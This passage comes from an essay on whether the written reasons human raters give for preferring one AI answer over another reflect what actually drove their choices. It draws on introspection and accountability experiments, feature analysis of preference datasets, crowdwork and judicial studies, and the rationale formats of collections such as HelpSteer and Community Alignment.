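The second and third columns matter because about half of the people choosing homes used a single attribute, and they could score a near-perfect correlation just by naming it. Others might have done well just by knowing which attributes they had ignored. Neither possibility explains much of the result for homes. People reported their method less accurately, though still well above chance. Between 35% and 47% correctly reported whether they had used each of the three shortcuts, compared with 17% expected from guessing.

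These correlations were higher than specialists expected. Morris and colleagues described the home study to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and none predicted more. Senior faculty were the furthest off, predicting 0.32 on average. But the specialists' predictions about the shortcuts were almost exactly right.

The researchers recruited observers to test whether people had only worked out their weights from their own choices. Each observer saw all of one participant's choices and tried to state that participant's weights, with a bonus for accuracy. The participants got no such bonus, but their correlations were higher by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, which puts the observers' at about 0.63 and 0.32. By contrast, in Nisbett and Bellows's study of job applicants, outsiders who had read nothing were about as accurate as the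 people who had made the judgments.

This is good evidence that people know things about their reasons that others can't work out. It doesn't prove that they look inward, because someone might already know that they hate small homes and infer from this what they must have done. The source of the knowledge hardly matters to a company that collects written reasons. Its engineers, like the observers, can infer weights from a rater's choices, but the rater could apparently tell them more.

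Still, participants had advantages that raters lack. The researchers told them at the start to pay attention to how they chose, and the table named every attribute, whereas raters have to notice for themselves how two pieces of prose differ. Participants also had no obvious reason to be ashamed of wanting a big kitchen, and Morris and colleagues expect people to be less accurate, or less frank, about social biases. The reports found to be accurate were ratings on a scale. Participants first described in their own words how they had chosen, which is much closer to writing a rationale, but the paper doesn't analyse those descriptions.

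Individuals' accuracy ranged from near-perfect to worse than chance. It wasn't predicted by a reasoning test, an attention test, people's experience of choosing homes or films, or questionnaires about how much insight they thought they had. A company therefore couldn't select self-aware raters by asking them how self-aware they are. It would have to compare each rater's reports with many of that rater's choices.

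A student thesis by Farber (2026) found much less self-knowledge about food choices. The 471 participants made 27 choices between foods that varied on nine attributes, and ranked the attributes by importance. Only 12.9% gave the top rank to the attribute that their choices suggested was most important, barely more than the 11% expected from guessing. But 27 choices are not many for estimating the weights a person gives to nine attributes. Morris and colleagues used 100 choices, after simulations showed that they needed a large number to measure individual weights accurately. Some participants' rankings may therefore have been more accurate than Farber's estimates of what mattered to them.

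### Whether raters mention real differences between answers

Homes in a table have only the nine features that the researchers gave them, whereas two AI answers can differ in countless ways. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026; first released in October 2025) introduces a way to find the features that distinguish answers automatically. The method turns each answer in a pair into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one list from the other. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, using about four for each pair. An AI model looks at pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the feature in words, such as "uses emojis".

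The researchers then use regression to estimate how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, allowing for length. In Chatbot Arena, headings and lists raised the chance by 19 points and refusing the request lowered it by 31. The features predict choices reasonably well, averaging 0.67 across the datasets on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.77 for a reward model.

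Some raters in the Community Alignment dataset wrote down why they preferred the winning answer. Movva and colleagues did not give the autoencoder these explanations. For 5,000 comparisons, they had an AI judge check whether the explanation matched any of the roughly four features that separated the two answers. The judge found a match for 60.4% of explanations, compared with 33.3% when the researchers substituted four random features that did not separate the answers.

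The second figure shows how easily a vague explanation can match something. If a third of explanations would match any four features by luck, about 41% must have named a real difference that the features captured, since 0.41 + 0.59 × 0.333 ≈ 0.604. This is a respectable result for brief comments and only 32 features.

The explanations that matched no feature may still have been true. Movva and colleagues removed requests with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions, partly because their method is unlikely to detect whether an answer is correct. If a rater wrote "A gets the facts right" about one of the remaining requests, there might have been no feature for it to match.

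However, a match shows only that the rater described a real difference between the answers. The autoencoder finds differences without using any information about which answer won, so a feature can separate two answers without having influenced the rater. For example, the rater who enjoyed the praise but cited the boiling point of ethanol described a real difference. A stranger who was told which answer won and asked to suggest a reason might well have described the same difference.

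Community Alignment could support a stricter test, because it records which rater made each choice. Movva and colleagues estimated that 18% of its raters prefer paragraphs to bulleted lists, against the general trend. If those raters complained about lists in their explanations and the others didn't, that would be much better evidence that the explanations reflected what each rater cared about. It wouldn't show that a particular answer lost because of its bullet points.

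Inferred weights can also mislead, and sometimes a written reason would be the better guide. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. When the researchers read the examples, they found that sustainability had nothing to do with what the users had asked. The weight alone could be misread as indifference to the environment, although 75% of the raters described themselves as being on the left or in the centre. A rater who wrote "this doesn't answer my question" would have identified the problem. Movva and colleagues say they can't be sure that any of their features cause people's choices, and add that a model trained on the data may learn the association anyway.

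The researchers also used the features to correct labels without reading any reasons. In Chatbot Arena, people often preferred an answer containing unsafe material to one that refused to produce it. The researchers reversed the labels of the 1,000 comparisons that showed this pattern most strongly, then trained a reward model on the changed data. Its accuracy on the safety questions of a standard test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, and it did about as well as before on everything else. This suggests that a company doesn't need rationales to fix a bad preference that is common and easy to recognise in the answers. Rationales would be more useful where the same choice could come from a good reason or a bad one.

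### Letting people correct a model's guesses

If a reason is made up on the spot, it shouldn't help anyone predict the person's other choices. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, July 2026) reports two experiments that come close to testing this. In one, 450 people judged moral dilemmas, and in the other, 449 people chose films.

The researchers first had an AI model list reasons that someone might give for each option and condense them into ten dimensions. These included privacy and respect for tradition for dilemmas, and humour and emotional depth for films. Participants then made 20 choices. After each one, some saw three guesses about what the choice revealed and could keep or remove each guess. Others could adjust each guess on a five-step scale, which for films ran from "skip" to "love".

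The researchers found each person's weights, θ, by making the following total as small as possible:

misfit to the choices + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖²

The misfit is the Bradley–Terry penalty for the recorded choices. The middle term discourages extreme weights. In the last term, θ̄ is a summary of the person's corrections, and μ determines how strongly the term pulls the weights towards θ̄. If μ is zero, the model learns from the choices alone. To test a model, the researchers left out one choice at a time, fitted the weights to the others and predicted the missing one.

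The table compares the model that used participants' corrections with one that had the same ten dimensions but ignored the corrections. Participants also saw each model's profile of their preferences and said which profile they preferred, on a six-point scale. Positive numbers in the last column indicate a preference for the profile that used their corrections.

| Task | How people corrected the guesses | Change in accuracy (points) | Preference for the corrected profile |
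|---|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | Keep or remove | +4.5 | +0.47 |
| Moral dilemmas | Adjust on a scale | +2.3 | +0.64 |
| Films | Keep or remove | −0.7 | +1.07 |
| Films | Adjust on a scale | +2.6 | +1.37 |

In three of the four cases the corrections improved prediction, so people were reporting something real about their preferences. The gains are modest, at most about one more correct prediction in every 22 choices. The loss of 0.7 points in the fourth case is small enough to be chance.

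The third row matters most to anyone who reads written reasons. People who kept or removed guesses about films clearly preferred the profile based on their corrections and rated its predictions as more accurate, though it predicted their choices no better. Their preference was stronger than the one people showed for corrected profiles about dilemmas, where the corrections did improve predictions. One likely explanation is that the film profile repeated what people had just said about themselves. The last two columns don't describe exactly the same models, because the profiles people saw used rougher settings than the accuracy test. Wojtowicz and colleagues say these rougher settings understate the method's gains. Still, a fairly clear lesson for rating projects is that a rater's agreement with a summary of their reasons doesn't show that the summary is accurate.

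The corrections helped most when the model had only a few choices to learn from. As choices accumulated, the model that ignored the corrections caught up. Stated reasons seem to partly substitute for data about choices. A company with hundreds of labels from a rater may learn little more about that rater's general preferences by asking for reasons, though it might still learn something about an unusual choice.

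Corrections could also improve prediction by changing what people choose. Someone who has just agreed that they love emotional films may pick another one to be consistent, much as people in the card trick often went on to choose a face they had mistakenly defended. Participants were also responding to suggestions, which is easier than writing a reason unprompted. They could respond only to the dimensions on offer, so they couldn't report, for example, that they chose an option because it was on the left.

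Wojtowicz and colleagues also applied their method to AI answers and found 15 dimensions, including conciseness, clarity and structure. These captured only 6% of the variation among the answers, compared with about 15% for films and dilemmas, and the researchers did not test them on people. It is too early to assume that raters could correct guesses about AI answers equally well.

### Prediction and cause

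These results are more encouraging than the experiments with stockings and swapped faces, but they don't contradict them. The correlation of 0.80 that Morris and colleagues report covers only the nine attributes in the table. They randomised the order of the two homes, so a person who favoured whichever home came first would have made noisier choices without seeming to care more about kitchens or traffic. That person could report all nine weights correctly and not know that order had affected their choices. Morris and colleagues could therefore be right that people know how they weigh the attributes they attend to, even if Nisbett and Wilson are right that people overlook other influences.

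The pessimistic view is therefore too strong if it means that people generally don't know what they care about. A rater who consistently prefers short answers can probably say so. These studies are less reassuring for a company worried about flattery or loyalty to a client, because none of them measured how often people admit to a reason they would rather hide, and the company can't infer that rate from a high correlation for kitchens and plots.

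Inferred weights are better evidence of what caused a choice when the researchers decide which features each option has, as Slovic did, and as Morris and colleagues did in their studies of homes. If a feature predicted choices in those studies, it had probably affected them. Researchers don't control the features of real answers in this way, so two features may often occur together. Suppose a rater always picks the more confident answer, and in 80% of pairs that answer is also the more accurate one. Accuracy will then predict 80% of the rater's choices without influencing any of them. If the rater sincerely writes "more accurate" every time, the statistics will appear to confirm that reason, even though confidence determined every choice.

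A researcher who measured confidence could separate the two by looking at the other 20% of pairs. But another unmeasured feature might accompany confidence, and no number of recorded choices can rule out every such feature. A more direct test would rewrite the answer in a less confident tone, keep its facts the same, and check whether the rater still picks it.

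## Trials of what asking for reasons does to the judgment

Asking raters for a written reason may change their judgment. A rater who knows they must give a reason may read more carefully, or may abandon an answer they liked because they can't say why they liked it. This effect isn't visible in the finished record, which contains only the choice each rater made when asked for a reason. Testing for it requires giving some randomly chosen raters the same comparisons without asking for reasons.

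That comparison measures whether asking for reasons improves judgments, not whether it reveals their grounds. A company that screens rationales gets both effects at once. In the earlier example, 20% of approvals had bad grounds, and a reader with 30% disclosure and 5% false alarms cut this to 15.6%. Suppose that having to write a reason makes raters more careful, so that only 15% of approvals have bad grounds before screening. The same reader then cuts the figure to 11.5%, but more than half of the total improvement would have happened even if nobody had read the reasons. If the requirement instead pushes raters towards answers that are poor but easy to defend, and the share of bad approvals rises to 25%, screening only brings it back to 19.7%, about where it was before the company asked for reasons.

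### Jam and posters

The best-known evidence of harm comes from Wilson and Schooler's *Thinking too much* (1991), which compared 49 students' ratings of strawberry jams with those of trained experts. The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, taken from Newell and Shanks's book *Open Minded*, gives the details. All the students tasted five jams. Half then wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while the others wrote about why they had chosen their university subject. The correlation with the experts' ratings was 0.11 for the students who had analysed their reasons for liking or disliking the jams, compared with 0.55 for the others.

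The psychologists' explanation builds on Nisbett and Wilson's work. People often can't say exactly why they like something, so they write whatever is easy to put into words, such as how chunky the jam is. They then adopt the opinion those words imply.

People can reasonably like a jam that experts dislike, so the jam study doesn't show that the students were worse off. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues raised this objection themselves in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993), and instead measured how satisfied people later were with their choices. They showed 43 female students five posters, one by Monet, one by Van Gogh and three humorous ones, including one of a cat on a rope. About half the students described why they liked or disliked each poster, and the rest wrote about their studies and career plans. Everyone then rated the posters and picked one to take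 home.

Of the 21 students who had not analysed their reasons, 20 took a painting, compared with 14 of the 22 who had. The other eight in that second group took a humorous poster. About three and a half weeks later, an experimenter telephoned the students with questions such as whether they still had the poster, whether they had hung it up and how much they liked it. On the combined answers, students who had analysed their reasons were about half a standard deviation less satisfied.

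The written reasons suggest why. Students wrote about twice as many points in favour of each humorous poster as against it, but nearly as many against each painting as for it. Apparently it is easier to explain what is good about a humorous poster than about a painting. An assistant estimated from the reasons alone how much each student liked each poster, and these estimates correlated at 0.93 with the students' later ratings.

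A company that screens rationales would welcome a correlation of 0.93, since it means the reasons matched the ratings almost perfectly. The reasons may well have been the true grounds for the ratings, because the students had formed new opinions while writing. But the new ratings, though easier to explain, were a poorer guide to what the students would like. Among the roles Coyne describes for raters, this would matter most where ratings are supposed to be evidence of what a community prefers, because users won't write out their reasons before deciding whether they like an answer.

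Newell and Shanks doubt that the jam study shows that thinking is harmful. The students' reasons matched their ratings in that study too, possibly because they wanted to look consistent to whoever read both. Most students also tasted all five jams before explaining any of them, so they may have forgotten the tastes and relied on features that were easy to name. In an early version, five students gave their reasons straight after each jam and agreed more with the experts, but that sample is too small to prove much.

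The poster study deals fairly well with the first objection. The experimenter told students that nobody would collect their reasons, threw the pages in a bin before the ratings began, and had students put their ratings through a slot in a box. The students had no reader to impress, though they may still have wanted to be consistent with themselves. The second objection doesn't apply, because the posters stayed on view.

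The finding has held up only moderately. In a second study, Wilson and Schooler had 243 students choose among psychology courses, and those who analysed their reasons made choices further from the opinions of students who had already taken the courses. According to AcaWiki's *Thinking Too Much*, however, this group's ratings of the courses did not differ significantly from those of students who simply read about them, and its choices were harmed less than those of a group that had to assess every piece of information. The poster study confirms the general idea, but it comes from the same laboratory and depends on a difference of seven or eight people. A bolder claim from the same field, that people choose better when distracted from a decision than when they think about it, has held up much worse. Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues reported this advantage, but an experiment with almost 400 people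 did not find it. Their claim is different from Wilson's, but the failure to confirm it is a reason for caution about small studies of the harm that thinking does.

Even if the effect is real, Wilson and colleagues' account suggests it should occur only when the reasons that come to mind conflict with the person's first reaction. They don't expect it for a can opener, because the plausible reasons for liking one are probably the real ones. The effect also seemed weaker among students who had taken more art courses, although the difference was not statistically significant. For a rater, checking whether a program runs is like judging a can opener, while comparing two poems, or the warmth of two replies to a grieving user, is more like judging the posters.

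The first reaction also has to be worth preserving. *Deliberation decreases the likelihood of expressing dominant responses*, a 2020 paper, uses the poster study as an example of a case where an immediate feeling is a good basis for a decision, since a poster only has to please its owner. But a rater's immediate feeling about a flattering answer is a bad basis for judging its accuracy. Wilson and colleagues likewise write that examining one's reasons could help when the first reaction is something like racial prejudice.

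### Writing for an audience

Unlike the poster students, raters write their reasons for someone who may reject their work. Itamar Simonson's *Choice Based on Reasons* (1989) studied how expecting to justify a choice affects shoppers. It examined the attraction effect, in which adding a product that is clearly worse than product A but not clearly worse than product B leads more people to buy A, perhaps because they can now name a product that A is better than. It also examined the compromise effect, in which a product becomes more popular when it is the middle option. Both effects tended to be stronger among people who expected to justify their choices to others.

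Neither effect can occur in its usual form when a rater compares only two answers, but some projects, including Community Alignment, show four. Shane Frederick and colleagues reported in 2014 that the attraction effect is reliable when people compare numbers but mostly disappears when they look at pictures or read descriptions. AI answers are mostly prose, so the effect may be weak for them. The more general risk is that raters choose what they can defend. "B leaves out the third step" is easier to defend than "A is better judged", so required reasons might favour long, complete answers over well-chosen ones. This is a guess based on shopping experiments, and a company would have to test it on its own raters.

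Accountability can also improve judgment. In their research review *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that people think more carefully and self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also be well informed, interested in accuracy, more concerned with how people reached the judgment than with the judgment itself, and entitled to ask for an explanation. People who know what the audience thinks tend to move towards its view, while those who have already committed themselves tend to look for arguments to defend their position.

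An earlier experiment by Tetlock shows why the timing matters. People read the evidence in a murder case, and those who didn't expect to justify their verdict gave too much weight to whatever they read first. Those who knew in advance that they would have to justify it did not. Telling people only after they had read the evidence did little to reduce the error.

This is encouraging because the order of the evidence is a mere cause, which screening can't catch but careful reading might prevent. Accountability doesn't reduce every irrelevant influence, though. In other experiments by Tetlock and Richard Boettger, people who had to justify their predictions were swayed more by useless details about a person, apparently because they tried to use everything they had read.

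Rating projects satisfy some of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions better than others. Raters know from the start that they will have to give a reason, and the company is entitled to ask for one. But raters can learn a good deal about what the company thinks from long guidelines, and a company that keeps or drops raters based on how often they agree with its staff is judging them by their verdicts. Raters in that position have an incentive to predict the staff's choice and then justify it.

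### Web pages with and without a supporting passage

The trial closest to rating AI answers comes from research on search engines. In *Why Is That Relevant?*, McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016) hired people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to judge whether web pages were relevant to a search. In the standard version, workers only gave a rating. In the second, they also had to copy two or three sentences from the page to support their rating. In the third, one worker rated the page and copied a passage, and others then saw both and either confirmed or changed the rating. For each version, the researchers collected five judgments per page on 700 pages and compared them with existing expert judgments.

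| What the workers did | Accuracy of one rating | Accuracy of five combined | Agreement between workers (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a rating | 65% | 86% | 0.61 |
| Gave a rating and copied a passage | 80% | 92% | 0.79 |
| First worker copied a passage, others reviewed it | 85%, after one reviewer | 96%, with four reviewers | 0.85 |

The first two rows measure the effect of the requirement alone, because the researchers ignored the passages when calculating them. With five ratings combined, errors fell from 14% of pages to 8%. The researchers then used the passages as a filter, dropping ratings whose passages had little in common with anyone else's, and errors fell to 4%. None of the other studies separates the effect of the requirement from the effect of using the passages as clearly.

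The larger measured gain, from 65% to 80% for single ratings, deserves less weight because the 65% may understate how good ordinary ratings were. If each worker were right 65% of the time and made mistakes independently, a majority of five would be right about 76% of the time, but in the standard version it was right 86% of the time. The 65% is also not far above the 54% that a worker would score by calling every page relevant.

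Some of the gain probably came from discouraging carelessness. Workers asked only for a rating can click at random and collect five cents. McDonnell and colleagues designed the copying task partly so that inventing a plausible passage would take as much effort as doing the job. Workers could also choose their tasks, and those who wanted easy money may have avoided the version that required more work for the same pay. In that case, the requirement would have improved the pool of workers as well as their judgment. A company whose trained raters already read the answers carefully should expect a smaller gain.

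Asking for passages added little time for experienced workers. Those who had done at least 20 tasks took an average of 29 seconds with a passage and 27 without. Highlighting phrases had increased the time for Zaidan and colleagues' annotators by a factor of roughly two or more. McDonnell and colleagues think experienced workers have to find the decisive part of the page anyway, so copying it adds little time. Only 8% of workers reached 20 tasks, but they did about half of the work.

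The filter also has a drawback for AI ratings. It keeps workers who point to the same passage as somebody else, which makes sense when most people can recognise a relevant page. But on a political question, or when only one rater in five notices a subtle error, it could discard the most useful judgment.

The reviewers' results are good evidence that a visible reason helps other people correct a rating. The first workers were wrong about 22% of pages. The reviewers corrected 18 of those 22 percentage points and introduced no new errors. These figures match the 96% accuracy with four reviewers, so a single reviewer would correct far fewer errors. No group of reviewers saw the first rating without the passage, so nobody knows how much of the improvement came from the passage and how much from having more people look at the page.

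In a pilot study, the team's workers agreed with one another and with one of the researchers, but not with the expert judgments they were supposed to match. The researchers never found out why, because the experts had left only their verdicts, without reasons. Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2018), in *Crowd vs. Expert*, later collected roughly 25,000 judgments with rationales, partly to learn from them why assessors disagree.

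A passage copied from a web page, like the boiling point in the ethanol example, can support a rating without having led to it, so it isn't quite the kind of reason that screening requires. McDonnell and colleagues showed that asking workers for supporting passages makes their ratings more accurate, but they didn't test whether the passages had persuaded the workers.

### What developers say about required reasons

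People who build preference datasets often claim that asking raters for reasons improves AI ratings. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, write that requiring reasons encourages raters to consider the context and trade-offs more carefully, which makes the results more reliable. They support this by citing earlier rating projects, not by comparing raters who gave reasons with raters who didn't.

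*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes one such project, run at Nvidia. Every rater had to justify every preference, so the project had no comparison group to measure the effect of giving reasons. Its figures also do not suggest that the justifications made raters agree. Agreement on the raw preferences was 0.49, on a scale where 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.84 after the team kept only the three most similar ratings of each pair and dropped pairs on which even those differed widely. This filtering would have raised agreement with or without reasons.

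Raters in this project also preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. The team suggests that stronger models may have written more of the second answers, or that raters favoured the answer they read last. If raters did favour the last answer they read, writing a justification did not eliminate this bias.

The developers' claim is plausible, and the search experiment supports it for paid workers doing quick tasks. It is still an assumption for trained raters comparing AI answers, but a company could test it cheaply by not asking some of them for written reasons.

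### Judges who write before deciding

*Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* (Liu, 2018) reports three experiments with serving Chinese judges, who, unlike most raters, are experts with years of practice in giving reasons. In the first, some judges encountered something designed to make them feel negatively towards the defendant. It affected those who went straight to a decision significantly more than those who had to write down their reasons first.

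The second experiment replaced the writing with a compulsory period of deliberation and found a similar benefit. Writing may therefore help mainly by stopping people from acting on their first reaction. If so, a rating form that disabled the "submit" button for half a minute might improve judgments about as much as asking for written reasons does, but it would not show the raters' reasons.

Spamann and Klöhn's American judges all wrote reasons and were still biased, so writing reasons is not enough to remove the bias. This doesn't contradict Liu, because the study had no judges who didn't write reasons and so can't show whether they would have been more biased.

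Any remaining bias may also become harder to see. In further experiments, Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, found that judges may use a range of legal techniques to justify decisions influenced by irrelevant factors. Requiring written reasons could therefore reduce the number of biased decisions while giving the remaining ones respectable arguments. A company would then have better labels on average, but it couldn't identify the bad ones by reading the reasons.

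In Liu's third experiment, judges delegated the writing of their reasons, as judges sometimes do with a clerk, and this reinforced their biases. Rating projects could easily make the same mistake by having an AI model draft a reason after the rater has chosen an answer. The rater would then have an argument for the choice without having to find one, and readers would see the model's rationale instead of the rater's. Liu and Li (2024) argue that a similar arrangement in courts, where a judge decides, an AI system writes the reasoning and the judge revises it, could strengthen judges' prior beliefs, though their experiment with real judges gave mixed evidence.

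### Thinking aloud and explaining

All these experiments asked people to explain or support a judgment. The psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that this differs from thinking aloud, in which people say their thoughts as they work. Thinking aloud requires no new information, so it should slow people down without changing how well they do. Explaining requires people to produce something they might not otherwise have thought of, which can change their thinking.

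In 2011, Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best tested the distinction between thinking aloud and explaining by pooling 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who spoke during a task with people who worked silently. Thinking aloud had no detectable effect on performance, with an average correlation of −0.03. People who had to describe or explain what they were doing performed better than people who worked silently. Both groups of speakers usually took longer than the silent group.

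Thinking aloud may still harm performance on some tasks, even if its average effect is near zero. Some later researchers have found that it interferes with insight problems, which people solve by suddenly seeing them differently. Wilson and colleagues also cite experiments by Jonathan Schooler in which people who described a face in words became worse at remembering it.

The pooled result probably differs from the jam and poster results, where explaining did harm, because the studies measured different kinds of success. In the pooled studies, doing well generally meant getting something right, and having to explain a step helps people notice that it is wrong. The students choosing posters had no mistake to catch, and explaining made them attend to features that mattered less to them once they got home. If so, asking for reasons should help raters who check a calculation but may mislead raters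 who choose between two styles.

Thinking aloud is better suited to showing what was on a rater's mind. A rater who reads a flattering answer might say, "Oh good, it likes the second verse," and then write "A is more detailed" in the reason box. A recording would show that the rater noticed the praise, but not that the praise decided the choice. Like a written reason, it would not reveal the effect of an answer's position, and a rater who knows that an employer is listening may not mention the praise aloud either.

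### When to ask

The best time to ask therefore depends on which effect the company wants. If it wants raters to judge more accurately, it should ask for the reason before the rating. Liu's judges wrote their reasons first, and Tetlock's readers had to know, before they saw the evidence, that they would be asked to justify their judgments. Asking first suits questions with a right answer or a clear rule. It doesn't ensure that the reason given is the real one, as Norton and colleagues' experiments suggested. It also risks changing a rater's preference to fit whatever reasons are easiest to write, so it works poorly when the company wants to know which answer people like.

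For preferences, the software should store the rater's choice before the reason box appears. That protects the first choice of the day but perhaps not later ones, because after one comparison the rater knows that a reason will be requested and can pick the answer that is easier to defend. Asking for reasons on a random tenth of comparisons would weaken this pressure, though raters would still know that they might have to explain any choice, and nobody could screen the other nine-tenths.

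A company that mainly wants to learn what raters notice could have a few of them think aloud, since this seems to disturb their judgments least. Transcripts are too slow to collect and read for every label, but they could show which influences are missing from the written reasons. Guided interviews like those of Petitmengin and colleagues, in which nobody asked "why", would serve a similar purpose after raters have made their choice.

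The company could also have raters choose, write a reason and choose again, and keep both choices. It would then know which labels changed, but not whether writing caused the change, because some raters would switch after any second look. To find out, it would need another group to choose twice with only a pause in between, as in Liu's second experiment.

None of these arrangements replaces a group of raters who are never asked for reasons. The company would have to keep each rater in the same group for every comparison, because someone who has spent the morning writing reasons may go on judging as if they had to give one. Experts could then check a sample of labels from each group without knowing which group a label came from. Where no expert can say who is right, the company could copy the poster experiment and ask raters a few weeks later which answer they would rather have had.

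## What rating projects collect when they ask for reasons

Raters can admit to a bad reason only if the form lets them. Some projects give them an empty text box, others list qualities to score or criteria to weigh, and many have rules about how to write a reason.

### One choice in five formats

The table gives illustrative entries for the earlier rater who picked pleasant praise for a poem (answer A) over the correct remark that its second verse does not scan (answer B).

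| Format | What this rater might submit | What a reader could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Free-text reason | "A is warmer and more encouraging" | The choice was about tone, if the rater mentions it |
| Scores on named qualities | A: helpfulness 5, correctness 4. B: helpfulness 3, correctness 5 | The more correct answer lost |
| Marked passages with error types | B's remark about the second verse, marked "awkward phrasing" | The remark is true and clearly worded |
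| Critique of one answer | "The response is perfectly helpful. It responds to the poem's imagery." | The critique of A never mentions the second verse |
| Weighted criteria | "Encourages the writer" +9, "Points out technical faults" +2 | How much the rater says each thing matters |

Raters writing free text can give their real reasons, but they can also leave any reason out. When a rater doesn't mention praise, a reader therefore learns very little about whether praise influenced the rating.

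When raters must score each named quality, they can't skip one, and a reader can look for choices that the scores don't explain. But a rater who enjoyed A may sincerely give it higher scores for everything, much as the students who watched the warm teacher also liked his accent.

A marked passage is easier to check than a general remark. *e-ViL* (2021), a project on explaining judgments about images and sentences, had workers highlight the words that led to their decision and then write an explanation using at least half of them. Adding error types would make the marks more precise, but a list of errors wouldn't include "this pleased me", so the rater in the example could report the real reason only by misdescribing it as a fault in B.

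When raters critique each answer separately, they have to consider the faults of the one they preferred. But the two critiques may contain six or seven points between them without showing which point decided the comparison.

Weighted criteria are the only format here in which raters state how much each consideration counts. Even a sincere rater may leave that out of a written reason like "B misspells a word". But the criteria describe what the rater wants from answers to a request, not why they approved a particular answer. Someone who honestly rates "points out technical faults" at +9 may still have approved an answer because of its praise.

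### The main collections

Nvidia has published three large sets of written reasons: HelpSteer2-Preference and the two parts of its successor. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes reasons for choosing between answers, and *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes critiques of single answers. Meta's Community Alignment dataset, introduced in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), includes explanations for some of its comparisons. OpenAI's *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) provides criteria from the company's 2025 study of public input.

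| Collection | Who took part | Size | What they wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Professional raters | 24,698 reasons for about 9,100 pairs | Free text, with little guidance |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Over 6,400 professional raters | 40,476 pairs | 10 to 50 words for each preference |
| HelpSteer3 critiques | Over 7,000 professional raters | 81,642 answers | 50 to 250 words about one answer |
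| Community Alignment | 3,603 paid raters in five countries | 233,319 comparisons | Free text for 44% of comparisons |
| CoVal | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | About 15,000 criteria for 986 requests | Ratings of six supplied criteria, and optional criteria of their own |

The HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines listed what raters should value, in order: following instructions, correctness, formatting and clarity. If two answers tied on everything, raters were to prefer the shorter one. The guidelines included little on how to write a reason, and the reasons averaged about four sentences.

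Wang and colleagues used an AI model to label what 6,618 of these reasons discussed. The model labeled 77.5% as discussing helpfulness and 61.4% as discussing correctness. Only 1.4% mentioned how friendly an answer was, 0.3% mentioned agreement with views the user had stated, and 0.03%, or about two reasons, mentioned agreement with views the user had only implied.

The team takes the low figures as a sign that its guidance kept raters focused on substance. That may be right, since the raters were judging answers to other people's requests, so flattery in the answers wasn't aimed at them. But the figures would look the same if raters had often preferred agreeable answers and called them accurate. The sample also included reasons only from raters whose preference matched the final label for the pair.

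HelpSteer3-Preference has stricter rules. Reasons must be at least ten words long, specific, grammatical and free of lists. The first sentence has to follow a pattern such as "@Response 1 is slightly better than @Response 2", which takes up eight of those ten words. Raters should also avoid first-person statements such as "I think that…".

A rater who follows these rules can't write "I liked what it said about my poem". Yet the same guidelines let "slightly better" reflect personal preference when two answers are similarly good. Raters may therefore choose by taste, but the rules lead them to describe that taste as a property of the answer. For example, a rater could write "A is more encouraging", which fits the rules and which a reader might accept.

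The guidelines also weaken the check that named scores could provide. Raters score each answer from 1 to 5 on overall helpfulness and four other qualities, and are told to keep their preference consistent with the helpfulness scores. A rater who notices a mismatch is likely to change one to match the other, which hides the conflict. Such mismatches can be common. In the earlier collection, raters consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the cases where both had the same helpfulness score. Wang and colleagues think that comparing answers brings out finer differences than scoring them. Some of those preferences may also come from influences that no score covers.

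The tick boxes for specific faults are more promising. One is for answers that "should have addressed a false premise, mistake, or ambiguity in the prompt". This comes close to identifying answers that go along with a mistaken user, and raters can tick it without admitting any fault of their own. If a rater ticks it for the answer they preferred, a reader has good reason to recheck the rating.

Written reasons can also show raters departing from their instructions. Under the HelpSteer3-Preference guidelines, length should usually have no direct effect on the ranking, but 31.2% of reasons contain words such as "concise", "longer" or "detailed". These words don't prove that a rater broke the rule, since some raters may have been breaking ties or have used "detailed" to mean complete. But a reader can use them to find ratings to check, which a label alone would not allow.

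Keyword counts like this one may be unreliable. Nvidia's 2024 paper reports words about correctness in 12.9% of the HelpSteer2-Preference reasons, while the 2025 paper reports 67.7%, using what looks like the same word list. The later figure is much closer to the AI model's 61.4%.

For HelpSteer3, raters critiqued two answers in turn and could revise both critiques before submitting them, which helped them avoid being too harsh about minor faults. Other raters then used the critiques to rewrite some of the answers. This tests whether a critique identifies a fault that someone can fix, but not whether the fault influenced the original rater.

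Community Alignment is better suited to finding out what individual raters care about. Zhang and colleagues paid raters by the hour instead of per comparison, which gave them less reason to rush. Raters could write in the first person, and one published explanation begins "I preferred Response D for its measured advice". They also supplied many of the requests, so they sometimes judged answers to their own questions.

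About 100,000 of the comparisons have explanations, and the median rater made 67 comparisons, so a reader could look for raters whose reasons shift to suit the winner, as participants' reasons did in the police chief experiment. The project had people audit the explanations, which probably discouraged careless entries but may also have taught raters which explanations pass. Movva and colleagues used these explanations in their matching test.

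### Criteria that people rate after ranking the answers

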